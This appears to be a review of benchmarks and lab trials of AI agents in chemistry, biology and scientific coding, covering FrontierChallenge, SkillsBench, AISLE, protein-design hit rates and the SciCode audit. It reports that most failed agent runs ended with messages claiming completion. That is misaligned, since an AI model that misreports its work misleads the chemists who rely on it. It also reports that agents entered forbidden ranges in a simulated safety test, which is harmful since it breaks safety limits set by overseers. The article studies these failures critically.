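*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 97 tasks, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Each task specifies the aim, the data and the files to hand in, and some need programs such as ORCA or LAMMPS. In one task, the agent receives a photograph of a chromatography plate on which a chemist has separated samples taken at five times during a reaction. The lines on the plate are slightly tilted, so the agent has to use the local geometry to measure how far each spot travelled. It must then deliver a script, five tables, an annotated image, intensity profiles and a report.

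A task-specific verifier checks the files and numbers, and a model judge grades the criteria that need interpretation. A run passes only if it scores at least 99.9 out of 100. The two best combinations of model and agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, each passed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), although their average scores were 87.9 and 86.6. The gap between average score and pass rate was much wider in some fields than in others.

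| Field | Tasks | Best average score | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

Su and colleagues accept that differences in grading explain part of the contrast between quantum chemistry and electrochemistry, so the results don't show that agents can do the first but not the second. The model judge grades each criterion three times and the scores are averaged, so losing a single point in one grading lowers the total to 99.67 and the run fails. Shortfalls on judged criteria appeared in 97% of the failed runs in materials characterisation but only 43% of those in quantum chemistry. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models under test.

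The agents' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, which gave 970 runs in a common format. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message worded as if the task were complete, as did about 90% of the 121 that passed. Only around 15% of the runs with such a message had passed, compared with 5% of the rest.

Su and colleagues identified these messages by searching for particular words, so the count may include agents that said a report was finished but admitted a gap in it. Many of the failed runs were also nearly complete. But 61% of the failed runs that scored below 50 used such language too, and they can't all have been near misses, so chemists still have to check the files even when the final message is confident.

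The models tested are older than the leaders on Terminal-Bench-Science, and newer ones would probably pass more tasks. The calculations were also fairly small. GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 7.8 minutes per task, and Su and colleagues excluded workflows that need GPUs for grading. In a separate review of how the agents worked, another model judge gave every agent its lowest marks for recognising limits and reasoning about failure. This fits the finding by You and colleagues that physics agents lack rigour and expert intuition more than knowledge.

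### Specialist tools or a terminal and documentation

People who build agents for chemistry disagree about whether to give them purpose-built tools or only a terminal and the software's documentation. Agents with purpose-built tools came first. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) described ChemCrow, which connected a language model to 18 tools for planning syntheses and discovering drugs. According to Dral and colleagues, the early agents for computational chemistry worked in much the same way. Experts wrote the functions in advance, and the model only chose which to call and with what values.

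A function that always writes a valid input file spares the model from learning a simulation code's peculiar format. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) cites earlier work by Jacobs and Pollice in which language models wrote plausible ORCA input files that often broke the program's conventions. A tool can also enforce good practice, for example by rejecting an unconverged result. *Crucible* provides 75 specialist tools, partly so that every model uses the chemistry software in the same way, as well as general tools for running Python and handling files.

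The argument against such tools is that experts have to write and maintain them, and that an agent gets stuck when a problem needs something the experts didn't foresee. Dral and colleagues report that their early agent, Aitomia, succeeded in 99.6% of single calculations, but its success rate was only 70.9% and 45.6% on two groups of tasks that left more decisions to it. They now see the field moving towards "skills" for general coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. A skill is a folder with written instructions for a type of job, often with scripts and examples. For instance, a convergence analysis skill in *MatHarness* (2026) covers tests of how a result depends on simulated cell size, sampling and similar settings. An agent can read the instructions and then write whatever code the problem needs.

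*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for the general approach. The agent it describes has no tools specific to chemistry or materials science. It searches the web for documentation and example code, inspects the installed packages, and runs three debugging agents in parallel when its code fails. The researchers tested it on 116 tasks in the two fields, with its memory of earlier tasks switched off.

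| Model | One attempt at the code, no search | With web search and debugging | Full CASCADE solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.4% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| O3 | 23.1% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 64.4% |

Ordinary search and debugging account for 54 of the 58 points in GPT-5's rise from 35.4% to 93.3%, which Huang and colleagues emphasise. The lower score comes from a system that could neither look anything up nor correct its code. The more elaborate design helped the weakest of these three models most, so its value may shrink as models improve. Claude Code, with a model from 2025 and no special preparation, scored 82.5%. But two-thirds of the tasks involve retrieving, processing or analysing data, and none of these scores shows that an agent would notice a false result like the one for uranium dioxide.

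*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without "skills", which are expert instructions prepared by people. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The 14 natural-science tasks gained the most, rising from 42.0% to 70.8%, compared with a rise of 11.6 points in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen less of the specialised procedures in training. SciCode makes a related comparison for single functions, with and without scientific background.

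The true benefit is probably smaller, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The sample is also small, at 14 tasks. Still, all 18 combinations improved, and the instructions could not contain the answer to a particular task.

Three of the combinations also tried the tasks with skills that the agent had written for itself, and they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened its own instructions, and sometimes the instructions presented errors as fact. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports that expert skills also worsened results on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, typically because the model could already do the tasks and the advice interfered. Cao and colleagues similarly found in SimulCost that worked examples improved the models' first guesses but made them worse at adjusting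 a setting over several tries.

A more elaborate harness can also help. In *EvoMaster*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared their research harness with Codex, using GPT-5.4 in both. Their harness averaged 58.0% over ten benchmarks against 40.3% for Codex, but it led by only 0.4 to 2.5 points on the three benchmarks of practical scientific problems. The researchers think the lead was smaller there because those tasks already give every agent code to run and results to learn from.

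An agent with a strong model, a terminal and documentation can do most short tasks in computational chemistry, and a few pages written by an expert often help it more than additional tools do. Specialist tools still make sense for weaker models and for checks that an agent should not be able to skip.

None of these studies tests the same model on the same research problem in both a specialist system and a general one, so they don't settle the dispute for long simulations. Dral and colleagues, who build specialist systems, have called for that comparison, with published studies as the tasks. They also want graders to check whether the calculations support the answer. Without that check, an agent that used the 300 eV cutoff and the 2×2×2 grid would get full marks.

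## Laboratory evidence in chemistry and biology

An agent can check a simulated energy by repeating the calculation with finer settings, but it usually can't use simulation to check whether a new protein will bind to a toxin, because an accurate enough simulation would take too much computing. Someone has to make the protein and measure its binding, or else rely on a prediction that may be wrong.

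OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without physical experiments. Laboratory work is expensive, and it takes time because cells have to grow. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, estimates that testing one set of AI-designed proteins probably cost $100,000 or more. Designing them took 12,500 hours on high-end GPUs, which would cost about $37,500 at the market price of about $3 an hour given in Wilke's *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026).

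Measurements are also noisy, which matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a test detects 90% of the proteins that bind to a target and wrongly reports binding for 2% of those that don't. If 100 of 1,000 designs bind, the test finds 90 of them and adds 18 false positives, so one hit in six is false. If only ten bind, it finds nine and adds about 20 false positives, so most hits are false. Laboratories therefore repeat promising measurements, which adds expense.

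### The experimental loop

Suppose an agent is looking for a protein that blocks a scorpion toxin. It hypothesizes that a small protein of a certain shape will fit against the part of the toxin that does the damage. The agent designs candidates, predicts which ones will bind and sends their sequences to a laboratory, where people or robots order DNA that encodes them, put it into cells that make the proteins, purify the proteins and measure whether they bind to the toxin. The agent then keeps, changes or drops the hypothesis and designs the next round.

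A negative result is hard to interpret. If a designed protein does not appear to bind a toxin, its shape may be wrong, but possibly the cells never made the protein, the toxin broke down in storage, or a pipette delivered too little liquid. Laboratories include controls, such as a protein that binds reliably, to tell these explanations apart. If the control also fails, the experiment is not evidence against the design.

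In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues propose adding a fast, inexpensive step before slow laboratory work. A language model predicts the outcomes of many possible experiments, and a researcher reviews the predictions and decides which experiments to run. This helps only if the predictions are accurate, or if the model can at least identify which ones are reliable.

To run the slow loop, an agent needs machine-readable protocols. An instruction such as "mix gently" must specify a speed and a duration before a robot can follow it. Published protocols also seldom work unchanged. Singhal describes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* how scientists adapt them to their own instruments, swap reagents and adjust incubation times. Singhal's company, Benchling, turned such adjustments from real experiments into a benchmark called BenchBench-Protocol. The best model, Opus 5, scored 59.2%. Models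 gave plausible answers but overlooked practical matters, for instance by treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't.

Instruments from different makers accept different commands, so an agent also needs a common interface. The interface for AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a benchmark that runs on real laboratory equipment, took nine months to get fully working, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). Samples also need tracking, because an agent that confuses two tubes will draw conclusions about the wrong mixture. 机器之心 also describes VERID, a Google Research system that keeps a digital copy of the laboratory and tracks the robot arms, reagent volumes and consumables. An agent can rehearse a procedure on the copy, with safety checks, before any equipment moves.

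Journals mostly publish successes, so records of failed experiments are harder to find. An agent that has learned only from papers may propose a reaction that several laboratories have already tried without success. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that Periodic Labs, a company founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, is trying to collect unpublished failures by running its own autonomous laboratories. A laboratory also needs safety limits that hold even if the agent ignores them, such as limits on temperatures and on which chemicals the robots may combine.

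### Tests that stand in for the laboratory

Most biology benchmarks involve no laboratory work, which makes them cheap to run. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou et al., 2026) contains 1,912 tasks meant to resemble everyday research. About two-thirds (1,287) involve finding or reading papers, patents, clinical trials, figures and tables, including a successor to LitQA2. Another 400 concern DNA and protein sequences, 125 faulty protocols, 86 require a database and 14 involve planning an experiment.

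In one type of sequence task, the agent designs primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the stretch that a reaction called PCR will copy. Many designs can work, so the verifier simulates the reaction with the agent's primers instead of comparing them with a single reference answer. In the 14 planning tasks, the agent plans a complete procedure for joining pieces of DNA and writes it in a simple format that a program can simulate. For the protocol tasks, experts introduced an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and described the bad result it would cause. The agent has to find the error.

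Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, in which agents have to write their own answers and often find the source material. But a simulated PCR assumes that the enzyme works and the sample is clean, so primers that earn full marks could still fail in the lab.

SciPredict tests whether models can predict experimental results. Its 405 questions come from studies in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements, and the model predicts the outcome by choosing an option, writing a short answer or giving a number. Models from late 2025 got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%.

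The experts were much better than the models at judging when a prediction was possible. They answered about 5% of questions correctly when they thought the answer required running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it could be predicted. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when they expressed very high confidence. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' judgement, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three points on average. The models' own notes usually lowered it, much as self-written skills did in SkillsBench.

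SciPredict doesn't test whether a model can choose an experiment or learn from its result. Contamination will also make the test less reliable over time. OpenAI's Bio-Probe avoids contamination by using 21 unpublished results from seven academics, according to the system card quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). However, 21 results are too few to distinguish between two models of similar ability.

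OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw data from routine experiments, a different skill from predicting results. The data include photographs of gels (slabs that separate DNA by size), plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI used raw data because images chosen for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity that scientists deal with every day.

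On BioBasicsBench, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, DeepTech深科技 reports. In one task, Astra correctly told two patterns of DNA bands apart but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong bacterial colony. In a lab, that mistake would have put the wrong bacteria into every later step. In another task, Astra missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. The benchmark uses existing data, so an agent does not decide what to measure and cannot rerun a smeared gel or take a sharper photograph.

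OpenAI's larger benchmark, LifeSciBench, has a similar limitation. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) cautions that the tasks are self-contained, whereas real researchers revise their plans as results arrive. GPT-Rosalind, the best model at launch, passed 36.1% of the tasks. It passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those that came with files or links.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LABBench2, directly tests whether agents can choose the next experiment. It takes 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and gives agents the evidence available at the time, but not the decision. Experts' criteria, 20 to 22 per task, reward agreement with the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but only 21% of those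 that required choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, the agents had to choose between two ways of cutting up DNA. All five picked the method with the higher main peak in its distribution of fragment sizes and ignored a broad shoulder of uncut DNA beside that peak. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to judge the whole distribution, it chose the same method as the laboratory. Similar hints reversed its answer on all five decisions they tried. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it. That seems right, but the hints also told the model where to look, and knowing where to look is part of a scientist's skill.

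Reilly and colleagues also count the laboratory's decision as correct, although another experiment that nobody ran might have worked as well or better. This weakness is hard to avoid in this kind of test. They work for Gamow Labs, which sells data of this kind. They also reworked any task that a model solved too easily, so, as with Terminal-Bench-Science, the scores don't carry over to ordinary work.

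### Protein designs tested at the bench

Protein design has had the most laboratory tests of agents' predictions. The usual goal is a "minibinder", a small protein that attaches tightly to a target. A minibinder that blocks something harmful might become a drug.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding across five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9%) bound. This success rate reflects the whole procedure, including the specialised models, not GPT-6.2 alone.

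A month earlier, Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) described a similar project with an internal research version of Claude. The model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, and the companies Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience tested 211 of its designs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026), Anthropic said 17 designs met its criteria for binding, across four of five toxins. None has yet been shown to neutralise venom, which takes more than binding because a protein can attach to a toxin without stopping it from working.

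Anthropic had reported a much higher rate in August. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Wilke quotes a passage in which Adaptyv, which did the tests, counted 354 binders among 1,320 designs.

| Designs | Tested | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, well-known targets (August) | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |
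| Claude, scorpion toxins (October) | 211 | 17 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6.2, new minibinders (November) | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| OpenAI, redesigned loops of six small antibody fragments (November) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| OpenAI, redesigned parts of five therapeutic antibodies (November) | 272 | 179 | 66% |

In the bottom two rows, the model started from antibodies that already bound and had to rewrite parts of them without destroying the binding. This is much easier than designing a binder from scratch, so the last column is not a fair way to rank the models.

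Even among new designs, success depends heavily on the target. A protein with a deep pocket gives a binder more to hold on to than a flat or flexible one. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists OpenAI's 35 hits by target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If the 322 designs were split evenly, with about 64 per target, hit rates would range from 28% for IL-17A to under 2% for TrkA.

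The mix of targets alone can produce a gap as large as the one between Claude's two projects. A model that succeeds with 30% of its designs on easy targets and 3% on hard ones would have an overall success rate of 24.6% if it made 80 designs for easy targets and 20 for hard ones. The same model's rate would be 8.4% if it made 20 designs for easy targets and 80 for hard ones.

Whether a design counts as a hit also depends on the concentration at which it is tested. Biochemists measure binding strength by the dissociation constant K, the concentration at which the protein occupies half of the target. If the designed protein is in large excess over the target, it occupies a fraction c/(c + K) of the target at concentration c. A weak binder with a K of 1,000 nanomolar therefore occupies half of the target at 1,000 nanomolar but only 1% at 10 nanomolar. A laboratory testing at the higher concentration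 may record a hit where one testing at the lower concentration records a miss.

Stricter selection before testing can also raise the hit rate, even if the generated designs are no better. 机器之心 reports that Claude generated 318,000 designs in the scorpion project and that the laboratories tested about one in 1,500.

凤凰网 compares GPT-6.2 with RFdiffusion, a specialised design model whose original paper reported a 19% hit rate, but for these reasons the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 is worse. The gap between 8.1% and 10.9% also doesn't show that OpenAI's model is better than Anthropic's, because a gap of that size could arise by chance even if both had worked on the same targets.

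A comparison on a single target is more informative. On the protein TREM2, 80% of Claude's designs bound, against 38.3% in an earlier competition that Adaptyv ran. Wilke, who is sceptical of the claims made for Claude, points out that it mostly ran existing design tools and followed 16,000 words of instructions. Wilke doubts that extra computing explains the result, because leading groups use similar amounts. Newer tools or luck might explain it, or Claude might have learned which settings work from published results for the same targets. This last possibility is a form of contamination, and a bench test doesn't rule it out, because the test shows that the proteins bind but not that the agent would do as well on a target nobody has studied. The lower rate on scorpion toxins is consistent with this concern but doesn't confirm it, because the model and instructions were also different.

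### Robotic laboratories

In all these projects, the agent handed its designs to a separate laboratory. Coscientist was an early attempt to connect a language model to the laboratory equipment. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built the system around GPT-4 and described it in 2023. It looked up how to run two standard reactions that join carbon atoms and wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot. The chemists, who still had to move the plates by hand, found the intended products in the mixtures.

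At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials from powders, robots do most of the carrying, mix and bake the powders, and scan the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the work stops, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely, sometimes from bed. In the early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

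The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, though this figure would be more informative if reported with the hours people spend on repairs. People still set the research direction and have to check the conclusions. In 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

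Robots are most useful to an agent when they can return a reliable score for many attempts. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The system used cell-free synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. According to DeepTech深科技, it tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds. The process resembles AlphaEvolve's search for mathematical objects, except that a robotic laboratory replaces the evaluator. The result shows that an agent can improve a recipe when people have already chosen the aim and the measure of success.

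AISLE gave agents far fewer attempts. It connected seven models to two automated laboratories, where they ran 4,079 experiments. The experiments used simple chemistry in solution, such as mixing liquids to match a colour, because it is cheap and quick. The equipment ran for 46,626 minutes in all, or about 11 minutes per experiment, whereas many experiments with cells take weeks.

Most of the optimisation tasks allowed 12 rounds. When the models had to match a colour with eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs met the strict standard. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 on optimisation in simulation but 16.46 on real equipment. Its overall score of 41.19 was still the highest of any model that completed all the laboratory tests.

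The organisers also made the pipettes deliver the wrong volume partway through some runs, without telling the models. The models got back to the target in 12 of these 20 runs. Gemini, which had the best score for ordinary optimisation on real equipment, failed in all three of its runs. Claude retested an old recipe and noticed that something had changed, but kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi attributed the inconsistency to noise and never recovered. Some models compensated for the error by adjusting their recipes, but 机器之心 reports that they showed little ability to identify the faulty equipment and ask for a calibration, as a human technician normally would.

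AISLE tested safety only in simulation. The organisers marked certain results, such as a range of colours, as forbidden and told the models in advance. To pass, a run had to reach its target without ever entering a forbidden range, and no run by any model passed. The forbidden colours were harmless stand-ins for real hazards, and a run could also fail by missing its target, so the result doesn't measure how often an agent would cause an accident. But GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for optimisation in simulation and only 24.98 for safety, so its low safety score is hard to explain by a general inability to find good recipes. In one run, the model GLM wrongly predicted twice in a row that its next recipe would stay out of the forbidden range, and the second error ended the run.

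## SciCode: writing scientific functions

Tian and colleagues released SciCode, a benchmark of scientific functions, in July 2024. A model writes short Python functions, and a program runs them and checks the output, so unlike laboratory tests, SciCode needs only a computer. It became a standard measure of research-level coding, but in August 2026 *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues) reported that many of SciCode's tests reject correct code. Most scores published before then are therefore too low.

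### The problems

Scientists wrote SciCode's 80 main problems and divided them into 338 subproblems. The median main problem has three subproblems and the longest has 15. For each subproblem, the model receives a description, the function's name and inputs, and the output the function must return.

One main problem concerns the Haldane model, a simplified crystal in which electrons hop between the sites of a honeycomb. Physicists describe its electron states with a whole number, the Chern number, which determines how the crystal conducts along its edges. The language model has to write three functions that together map this number over a grid of two parameters. The first builds the matrix that gives the electrons' energies, the second computes the Chern number from the matrix, and the third repeats the calculation over the grid. If the matrix is wrong, the map will probably be wrong too,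 even if the other two functions are correct.

Most problems come from scripts that scientists wrote for their own work, many of them already used in published research. The scientists chose parts that depend on scientific knowledge, such as numerical methods, simulations and the formulas that turn raw measurements into physical quantities. A few problems rebuild methods behind Nobel Prizes, including density functional theory. Tian and colleagues often simplified the problems during revision because most were too hard for the best models of the time.

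| Field | Main problems | Subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37 | condensed matter (13), optics (10), quantum information (6), computational physics (5), astrophysics (2), particle physics (1) |
| Mathematics | 14 | numerical linear algebra (8), computational mechanics (5), computational finance (1) |
| Materials science | 13 | semiconductors (7), molecular modelling (6) |
| Chemistry | 8 | quantum chemistry (5), computational chemistry (3) |
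| Biology | 8 | ecology (6), biochemistry (1), genetics (1) |

Physics, mathematics and materials science supply 80% of the problems. The few biology problems are mostly ecology, and only one problem covers particle physics. Tian and colleagues set aside 15 main problems (50 subproblems) for developers to practise on, which leaves 65 main problems (288 subproblems) for scoring. The practice set includes every field, so at most seven biology problems and seven chemistry problems count towards a score. If biology were scored separately, one problem would change the result by at least 14 percentage points. A SciCode score is therefore mainly evidence about computational physics and numerical methods.

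### Tests and validation

Each function has to pass two kinds of test. Numerical tests compare its output with that of the scientist's reference code for chosen inputs. Domain tests check it against a published result or an exact solution. For example, one checks the temperature of the Ising transition, and another checks that a particle in a laser trap moves ballistically over very short times.

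Tian and colleagues checked every problem in three rounds. First, at least two scientists from the same field examined the question, the reference code and the domain tests. A scientist from another field then checked that the instructions were clear and complete, for example that they included every physical constant. Finally, GPT-4 attempted the steps, and the scientists studied its mistakes, rewrote ambiguous instructions and changed numerical tests that wrong code could pass.

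### Settings and the 2024 results

Testers can choose whether to give the model background text, in which the scientists explain the theory and often give the formulas. A model that gets this text mainly has to turn the stated science into code, while one that doesn't must also know or derive the science.

Testers can also choose whether to give the model the reference solutions to earlier steps, so that each step is tested separately, or make it build on its own functions, including any mistakes. They can count either the subproblems or the main problems solved. A main problem counts as solved only if every function passes and the combined program works.

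Tian and colleagues' standard setup gives the model no background and has it use its own earlier code, which is the closest to how a scientist would use a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the ten models tested this way, solving 26.0% of subproblems and 4.6% of main problems (three of 65). GPT-4o solved about three fewer subproblems but only one main problem. With background, the best scores rose to 35.4% of subproblems and 12.3% of main problems.

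In a separate experiment without background, three models received reference solutions to the earlier steps. They generally did better when given more solutions, perhaps because these served as examples. The benefit faded after about nine steps, possibly because the prompts became very long.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each step right, and its success at one step doesn't affect its chance at the next. Its chance of completing a three-step problem is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, and its chance of completing a 15-step problem is about one in 2,000. To complete half of all three-step problems, it would have to get about 79% of the steps right.

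Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than this formula predicts. With its subproblem score of 26.0%, the formula gives 1.8% for three-step problems, or about one problem out of 65, but the model solved three. With background, the formula gives 4.4%, and the model scored 12.3%.

One reason is that the steps of a problem tend to be easy or hard together. A model that gets 90% of the steps right in half of the problems and 30% in the other half still averages 60%, but it completes (0.9³ + 0.3³)/2, or 38%, of three-step problems. Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, so the steps aren't independent. If a wrong first function makes two correct later ones fail, the model loses three subproblems but only one main problem. Problems also differ in length. The 65 scored problems average 4.4 steps, but a model completes the short ones much more often.

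### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Published SciCode scores for strong models range from under 10% to about 60%, largely because testers measured different things. The newest models on SciCode's *Leaderboard*, which Tian and colleagues maintained, are from late 2024. The leaderboard's top model, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 28.5% of subproblems and 7.7% of main problems.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes HAL, a Princeton-led project that runs many agents on many benchmarks and records the costs. HAL's SciCode leaderboard counts main problems, and o4-mini and o3 share the best score of 9.23%, or six of 65. The o4-mini run used a simple harness with no examples in the prompt and cost $1.74, while the o3 run cost $111.11. In other harnesses, o4-mini on the same setting solved four problems for $165.90 and three for $46.30. The more expensive runs solved no more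 problems than the $1.74 run, but these are single runs that differ by only a few problems, so they don't prove that the elaborate harnesses lowered scores. HAL's team has paused updates, and the newest model listed dates from October 2025.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scores them by subproblem and gives them the scientific background, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Both choices raise scores. Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* explains that supplying the background lets small models compete on coding more than on scientific knowledge. Hu and colleagues recorded Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led with 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it replaced, GPT-5.5, were tied at 56%. Epoch AI republishes Artificial Analysis's scores, so its chart is not an independent measurement.

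| Source | Newest models | Background | Best subproblem score | Best main-problem score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | mid-2024 | no | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| Tian and colleagues | mid-2024 | yes | 35.4% | 12.3% |
| SciCode | late 2024 | no | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| HAL | October 2025 | not stated | – | 9.2% |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | yes | 60% | – |

The last two rows do not show a jump from 9% to 60% within a year. Two descriptions of the benchmark also pair the wrong problem and subproblem counts. HAL's page lists 65 main problems with 338 subproblems, but 338 is the total for all 80 main problems. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists 288 subproblems from 80 problems, but those 288 come from 65.

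In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised its time limit for running a SciCode solution from 60 to 300 seconds, because slow but correct code had been failing. It dropped the benchmark from its main index in October and now labels it "under review".

### The audit

Hu and colleagues suspected that the tests were flawed because the strongest models' scores had clustered just below 60%. For each of the 65 scored problems, one expert ran the reference code against its own tests and worked out the expected results again, and a second expert tried to refute every proposed correction.

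They found 263 defects, of which 192 could make correct code fail. These affected 155 of the 287 subproblems they scored and 58 of the 64 main problems. They removed the 65th main problem, on focusing a laser beam, because its instructions don't determine a unique answer.

The largest group of scientific defects, 77, involved conventions that the instructions left open. In one problem, the model has to factor a matrix into two others, Q and R. Reversing the signs of Q's last column and R's last diagonal entry leaves the product unchanged, so both factorizations are valid, but the test accepted only one. Another 33 defects were errors in the reference method or answer, such as a −2 that should have been +2 in a formula for rotating waves.

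In 22 cases, the result depended on the random numbers used. One test of a helium atom simulation required the output of a particular random sequence, so a correct program that drew its random numbers in a different order would fail. Hu and colleagues now require the average energy to be within 0.05 hartree (about 1.4 eV) of the known value. Some tolerances were also too strict. One test allowed a relative error of only 10⁻¹⁵, but two correct programs can differ by more than that because they round intermediate results differently.

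According to Hu and colleagues, a reviewer needed specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to recognise 150 of the 192 harmful defects. The original validation may have missed them partly because its last round looked for wrong code that passed, while these defects made correct code fail. An extra failure also wouldn't look suspicious when the best model fails three-quarters of the steps.

Hu and colleagues corrected the instructions, reference answers and tests, and tightened eight tests that were too lenient. They then ran twelve models on both the original and corrected versions, providing background and usually allowing one attempt. Seven of these models are shown here.

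| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems, original | Main problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
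| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

The models' ranking changed too. Seed 2.1 Pro had the best main-problem score on the original tests and came sixth on the corrected ones. One main problem is worth 1.6 points, so small gaps between single runs mean little.

Main-problem scores rose the most because one faulty test is enough to fail a whole problem. If one test in every three-step problem rejects correct code, a perfect model passes 67% of subproblems but no main problems, whereas a model with an independent 67% chance of passing each step would pass 30% of main problems. On the original tests, Kimi K3's main-problem score exactly matched the cube of its subproblem score, as expected for three independent steps. This was probably a coincidence, with faulty tests lowering the score by as much as the grouping of easy steps in the same problems raised it. On the corrected tests, Kimi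 K3 scored 76.6%, above the 71% that the same calculation predicts.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

Hu and colleagues found the defects, wrote the corrections and ran the models themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the team has validated the audit. The main risk is that the clearer instructions also made the problems easier.

One of their own experiments helps to separate the two effects. They regraded the code that GPT-5.5 had written for the original problems, using the corrected tests, and the number of subproblems passed rose from 160 to 200 of 287. When GPT-5.5 wrote new code from the corrected instructions, it passed 273. Better grading alone therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the rest came with the new instructions and a new run.

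Many of the additions look harmless. Stating whether an index starts at 0 or 1 gives away no science, and a model can't deduce which one the test's author intended. In another problem, the instructions gave a wrong formula for solving linear equations step by step. Replacing it with the right one gives the model no more help than the problem's author intended. These examples support Hu and colleagues' view that the corrections preserve the difficulty, but outside experts would have to review the full list to settle the question.

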